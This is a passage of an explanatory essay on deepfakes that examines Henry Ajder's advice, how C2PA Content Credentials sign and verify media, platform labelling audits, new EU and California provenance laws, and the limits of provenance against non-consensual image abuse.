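If software cannot settle most cases, one alternative is to ask viewers to be more careful. Ajder partly agrees. He told RTÉ that people need to rethink their relationship with digital media and recognise that "seeing is not necessarily believing". In the same answer, he said it is "not fair" to expect ordinary listeners to become a "digital Sherlock" who spots every fake with the naked eye, and that this would be unsustainable as fakes improve.

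Ajder can excuse the public from spotting fakes and still ask it to be suspicious, because these are different skills. A digital Sherlock studies the picture for flaws such as an odd hand or a missing blink. Someone who has stopped treating sight as proof may instead ask who published the picture and whether anyone else can confirm it. Better generators make the first skill less useful but affect the second much less, because people can still ask where a flawless fake came from.

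In June 2024, TechInformed asked Ajder how companies could stop criminals who clone an executive's voice. He recommended making employees aware that such fraud exists, having several points of contact, and going through a checklist across multiple people before any large transfer. He did not suggest listening for a robotic tone. Suppose a finance clerk gets a call from someone who sounds exactly like her boss. If she has to call the boss back on a known number and a colleague also has to approve the payment, the quality of the cloned voice hardly matters, because the criminal would have to deceive a second person or take over a second channel.

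Ajder told TechInformed that audio is "by far the most potent deepfake type", because it gives people fewer clues and they are better at judging what they see than what they hear. But voice is also the one area where he thinks some detection software works well. If he is right on both points, a bank would do better to use a voice detector on its phone line than to train its staff to listen for fakes.

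Ajder takes a similar view of schools and universities, telling The Creative Process that detection tools are not good enough to identify AI-written coursework with confidence. He mentioned proposals to examine students orally on their work, or to pick some at random to defend it, rather like a drug test. He acknowledged that oral examinations would need far more resources.

The evidence suggests that people can still help detect fakes. The Australian researchers whom Yildirim describes trained some people to recognise AI-generated faces almost perfectly, and the professional investigators in the test by Rettinger and colleagues did better than all six public tools. Ajder's remark is easier to defend as a claim about fairness and effort than about ability. Most people scrolling through a feed are not professional investigators, and the training covered only faces and may need repeating whenever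 generators change.

In these interviews, Ajder's advice is weaker for the public than for firms, because he gives firms a procedure to follow but mainly recommends an attitude to the public. A company can require a second approval before money leaves its account, but a voter who hears a "leaked" recording of a politician has nobody to call to check it. Ajder discussed a fake recording of the London mayor Sadiq Khan and said that the pretence of a secret recording makes it harder even for journalists to verify. He also thought that the people it was aimed at already believed such things about Khan, and a habit of checking does little for listeners who don't want to check.

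### Do warnings make people doubt everything?

Constant warnings that any video could be fake may also do harm, because people may stop believing real ones, which increases the liar's dividend. Ajder told RTÉ that people can fall for fake material and distrust real material at the same time, and he gave the Myanmar confession as his example.

Whether a warning or a lesson has helped depends on how it changes belief in genuine media as well as in fakes. In an invented example, people watch 50 real clips and 50 fakes. At first they believe 40 of the real clips and 25 of the fakes. After a warning they believe 25 of the real clips and 10 of the fakes. They now reject 40 fakes instead of 25, which would look like a great success in a study that showed them only fakes. But they judge 65 clips correctly both before and after the warning, so it has made them more suspicious without making them any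 better at telling real clips from fakes.

In daily life the result would be worse, because most of what people see is probably real. Among 1,000 clips with only 10 fakes, the same change in attitude would lead viewers to reject three more fakes and 297 more genuine clips. A general slogan such as "don't believe what you see" carries this risk. Ajder's "seeing is not necessarily believing" is only a little safer, because a nervous audience may miss the word "necessarily".

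The objection largely doesn't apply to his advice to firms, because a check can confirm a request as well as refute it. If the clerk calls back and the boss did ask for the payment, she can go ahead with more confidence. A warning is most likely to breed general distrust when it gives people a reason to doubt and no way to resolve the doubt. Watermarks don't resolve it for the ordinary viewer, since an unmarked photograph could be genuine or come from a generator outside the scheme.

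## Content Credentials, the approach Ajder prefers

A signed record gives the viewer a reason to believe a genuine photograph, which a warning cannot do. Ajder told The Creative Process in mid-2024 that a C2PA record can start when media is captured, "travels with it throughout its lifetime" and logs the edits people make "within that standard". He considers this "nutrition label" the most secure of the technical approaches.

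The log covers only changes made "within that standard", so it has a gap wherever somebody uses software that doesn't support C2PA. His interviewer also pointed out that many shoppers ignore nutrition labels, which Ajder did not address in the published interview.

### From the camera to the viewer

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera builds a manifest in three steps.

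1. It runs the image through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one pixel gives a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second image with the same one.
2. It writes statements about the picture, called assertions. C2PA (2025) requires at least two in every manifest: the hash, which ties the manifest to this picture, and a list of actions, here just "created". The camera may add its model, the time and the place.
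3. It gathers the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only a holder of the private key can produce it.

The camera saves the manifest inside the photo file. A certificate, the kind browsers use to check websites, links the key to the manufacturer. A camera with an internet connection can also add a trusted timestamp. Without a timestamp, the manifest becomes invalid when the certificate expires, but someone can add one before then.

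At the newspaper, an editor crops the picture in Photoshop. The crop changes the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches. Photoshop writes a second manifest, which records the crop and contains a hash of the new version, and signs it with Adobe's key. Katz (2026) explains in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next* that Photoshop also stores a hash of the camera's manifest in the new one, so that nobody can rewrite the earlier history undetected. Both signatures come from tools, so a newspaper that wants its own name in the record has to add a separately signed identity statement, according to *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) from IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body.

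A reader's software then makes three checks, which Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft describe in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). The software verifies the signature on the latest manifest, confirms that the signer's certificate leads back to a trust list, and hashes the picture again to see whether the result matches the stored hash.

If a forger adds a shark to the flooded street, the hash no longer matches. If he replaces the stored hash too, the signature fails. He can sign a new manifest with his own key, but the software will not find his certificate on the trust list. His easiest option is to delete the manifest, which leaves the software with nothing to check.

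### What a valid record proves

| What the software finds | What the viewer learns | What the viewer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash, valid signature, trusted signer | Who signed the file, and that nobody has changed it since | Whether the scene is true |
| Hash that doesn't match | The file changed after signing | Whether the change was malicious |
| Valid signature, signer not on the trust list | The file has not changed since someone signed it | Whether to trust that signer |
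| No record | Nothing | Everything |

A photographer can stage a scene or photograph a deepfake on a screen, and the camera will still sign the picture as one it took. Katz notes that Sony tries to prevent the second trick by recording depth, which reveals a flat surface. Publishers also make mistakes before they sign. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes a media company that used Content Credentials in its process for verifying videos and later had to correct a "verified" video because a social media user had mixed in older, unrelated footage.

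If the army had filmed the Myanmar confession with a signing camera and released the record, viewers would have had good evidence that the video was not a deepfake. But the record would not have shown that the minister's captors had forced him to speak.

A missing record currently proves nothing, because most cameras don't create one and platforms often remove it. IPTC, one of the approach's supporters, hopes that a missing record will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. That would make records more useful, but it would also cast suspicion on people without a suitable camera. Young and colleagues give the example of citizens who film human rights abuses. In The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Arosha Bandara of the Open University describes a "potential dystopia" in which people must mistrust all photography until someone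 authenticates it.

### How secure the signature is

Ajder's description of Content Credentials as "most secure" holds up well if it means that tampering leaves evidence. C2PA relies on public-key cryptography, which also protects online banking and which a forger has no realistic way to break. It checks content against a hash, which gives a definite match or mismatch, whereas detectors and watermark readers give estimates.

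The weak point is the device that holds the signing key, which can sign a false claim even when the cryptography works. Nikon suspended signing on its Z6 III in 2025 after a photographer found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on a picture the camera had not taken.

Young and colleagues find that a conventional offline camera cannot support a high-confidence result, and they recommend building secure chips into the hardware. The owner of an ordinary PC can alter the signing program or get another program to use its key. Phones are easier to protect, and data centres are safest. The team therefore has most trust in signatures on AI images that a company generates and signs on its own servers. This is awkward for Ajder, whose example was an authentic photo signed at capture. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem. C2PA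 now records a security level in each signer's certificate, but when the team wrote, there was no guidance on how platforms should show that level to viewers.

An attacker can also exploit how people read labels, without breaking the cryptography. In one of the team's scenarios, he uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photo. The tool correctly records the AI edit, but a platform that displays only "AI" then makes the real photo look fake. The team suggests showing the original as a thumbnail and marking the edited area, so viewers can judge how much the change matters.

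C2PA is not very secure if "secure" means hard to remove. A screenshot does not copy the metadata, which IPTC describes as "removable by design". A watermark can survive a screenshot, as it did in the McConnell case.

### Whether the record reaches the viewer

C2PA is voluntary unless a law requires it. Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony have released cameras that support it, and Google added it to a consumer phone, the Pixel 10. In August 2026, according to Katz, Apple had still not committed to the standard and Midjourney attached no record to its images.

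Files often lose their Content Credentials on social media. The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried the credentials and posted it to eight platforms. All eight stripped them. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was "altered or synthetic", in a description that viewers had to open.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger audit in October 2025. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, or about 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own generators.

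Most of the platforms then improved. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second audit, from March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram, the only one that had not improved, labelled 15 of 105 images. The generators were partly at fault, since Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to images from its own meta.ai. The system worked when both the generator and the platform supported it. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*.

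Ajder told Indicator, commenting on the March results, that platforms "may be making the right kinds of noises" but that the unified front was "just not there yet". This fits his 2024 warning about patchy adoption. He was criticising the platforms' use of labels and did not withdraw his preference for C2PA.

The audits measured labels on AI content, so they are weaker evidence about genuine photographs, although stripping affects both. LinkedIn displays a "cr" pin on signed pictures, but IPTC found that LinkedIn removes the record from the copy it shows, so readers have to trust LinkedIn's result. Most pictures online have no signature, so stronger signatures would not help readers check them.

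### Privacy

A record of where a picture came from can also expose the person who took it. The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, warns that C2PA data can include a creator's location and identity, and that other systems can copy it, analyse it and link it to commercial or government identity schemes. C2PA lets people redact some fields, such as location, but not the list of edits, and the manifest records the redaction. C2PA acknowledges in its analysis of possible harms that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases.

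C2PA intends Content Credentials to be optional for creators, but creators have less of a choice if platforms and viewers distrust files without them. Goldman (2025) reports in *Big Tech's standard for fighting AI fakes puts privacy on the line* that the World Privacy Forum also fears small outlets and independent journalists will not make the trust lists. The Forum's research ended in mid-2025 and did not review C2PA's new programme for approving signers, which may have answered some complaints about secrecy. Cost remains an obstacle. IPTC says a publisher's identity certificate costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year.

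IPTC's main solution for newsrooms is to strip all the C2PA data from a picture before publication and sign it again in the publisher's name. This protects a source well, but it also removes the record from the moment of capture, which Ajder emphasised, so readers have to trust the newspaper about everything that happened before it signed the picture. A photographer in danger would probably accept losing that record in exchange for the protection.

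### Recovering a lost record

C2PA's supporters have a partial answer to stripping. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* proposes using a watermark and a fingerprint alongside the signed manifest. The watermark holds a short identifier within the picture. The fingerprint is a code calculated from how the picture looks, and it stays roughly the same after small changes. The publisher also stores a copy of the manifest online.

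If a platform strips the manifest, the viewer's software reads the watermark and uses the identifier to find the stored copy. The software compares fingerprints to make sure the watermark has led to the right picture, then verifies the signature. The CAI accepts that this won't suit everyone, since a photojournalist who puts privacy first may not want anything on a server.

Young and colleagues examined how much confidence such combinations justify. They assumed that a company had signed the file in a secure data centre and used all three methods, then listed 60 possible combinations of results. Only 20 gave high confidence. In 16 of those, the file still had a manifest with a matching hash. In the other four, the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file exactly. A fingerprint match never gave high confidence without one of these hash matches. Some combinations are far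 more common than others, so 20 out of 60 is not a success rate.

A screenshot or a recompressed copy contains different data from the original, so its hash will not match exactly, even when the watermark leads to the right record. The viewer can see the history of the original but has no proof that the copy is faithful to it. The team suggests that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and that companies give forensic investigators access to weaker ones. A platform that followed this advice would show nothing for many screenshots that Durable Content Credentials could match to a record.

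The study does support Ajder's ranking in one important case, when somebody dismisses a real picture as fake. Young and colleagues write that a digital signature on the original is then the only trustworthy protection. They see detectors as a last resort for files that the other methods miss, and as the main defence against people who misuse open-source generators.

### What the law requires

The EU and California now require many AI companies to mark what their systems make, though neither law names C2PA. Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Katz, who leads policy at a company that develops provenance technology. Providers of generative AI must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. Those who use AI to make deepfakes must label them, with some exceptions. A July 2026 amendment gave providers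 of systems already on the market a few extra months to comply with the marking duty. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day for generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure in their output, offer users a visible one and provide a free checking tool. Later duties go further than the EU's:

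- From 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect and display provenance data that meets recognised standards, and must not strip it where keeping it is technically feasible.
- From 1 January 2028, makers of new phones, cameras and voice recorders sold in California must build in provenance records, which users can turn off.

The platform rule addresses the failure the Washington Post found. But Young and colleagues worry that it covers any widely adopted standard, including older kinds of metadata that anyone can edit, so platforms may display false information about a picture's origin.

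Early compliance was poor. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported in August 2026 that seven of the providers it examined did not appear to have a dedicated public checking tool. Only one of the other companies' tools recognised every image from its own generator. Better enforcement could fix that, but it would not affect a forger who uses an open-source generator.

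### Harm that does not depend on deception

The 96% figure from Deeptrace's 2019 report suggests a limit on provenance that better technology would not remove. Ajder told the European Science-Media Hub that most of the pornographic videos it counted targeted celebrities, mainly actresses and musicians, though some targeted private individuals. By 2021 he thought non-consensual image abuse still made up 90–95% of malicious uses, he told Angler, and that easier tools had shifted the threat towards private individuals. Almost all the victims were women.

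These videos can do harm without deceiving anyone. Deeptrace found some of them on sites dedicated to deepfake pornography, where visitors presumably know that the videos are fake. Those visitors would learn nothing new from a label, and a label would not restore the woman's privacy or her control over her own image. A record might help her convince an employer that a video is fake, or help investigators identify the tool used to make it, but only if its creator had left the record attached.

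The 96% figure describes the videos Deeptrace could find in 2019 and does not measure all the harm deepfakes do now. Provenance is more useful against fraud and faked news, which do rely on deception. Young and colleagues considered 14 kinds of risk, including non-consensual intimate images. They expected little benefit from any of their methods against some of these risks, but did not name which ones.

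In 2021, Ajder proposed tackling image abuse by "creating friction". He wanted app stores and platforms to remove malicious tools, and internet providers to consider blocking known services elsewhere. This would push the tools towards the dark web, where most people would struggle to find them. He also wanted states to prosecute offenders, so that victims would not have to bring civil suits.

He did not expect this to stop everyone, because the code was already public and a new site would replace each one that closed. He also opposed banning every technology that could make a deepfake, since many have legitimate uses. Friction can still prevent some abuse before there is a victim, which labels cannot do. He was more cautious about public campaigns, which could make clear that creating or sharing such images is a crime but might also lead people to tools they had never heard of.
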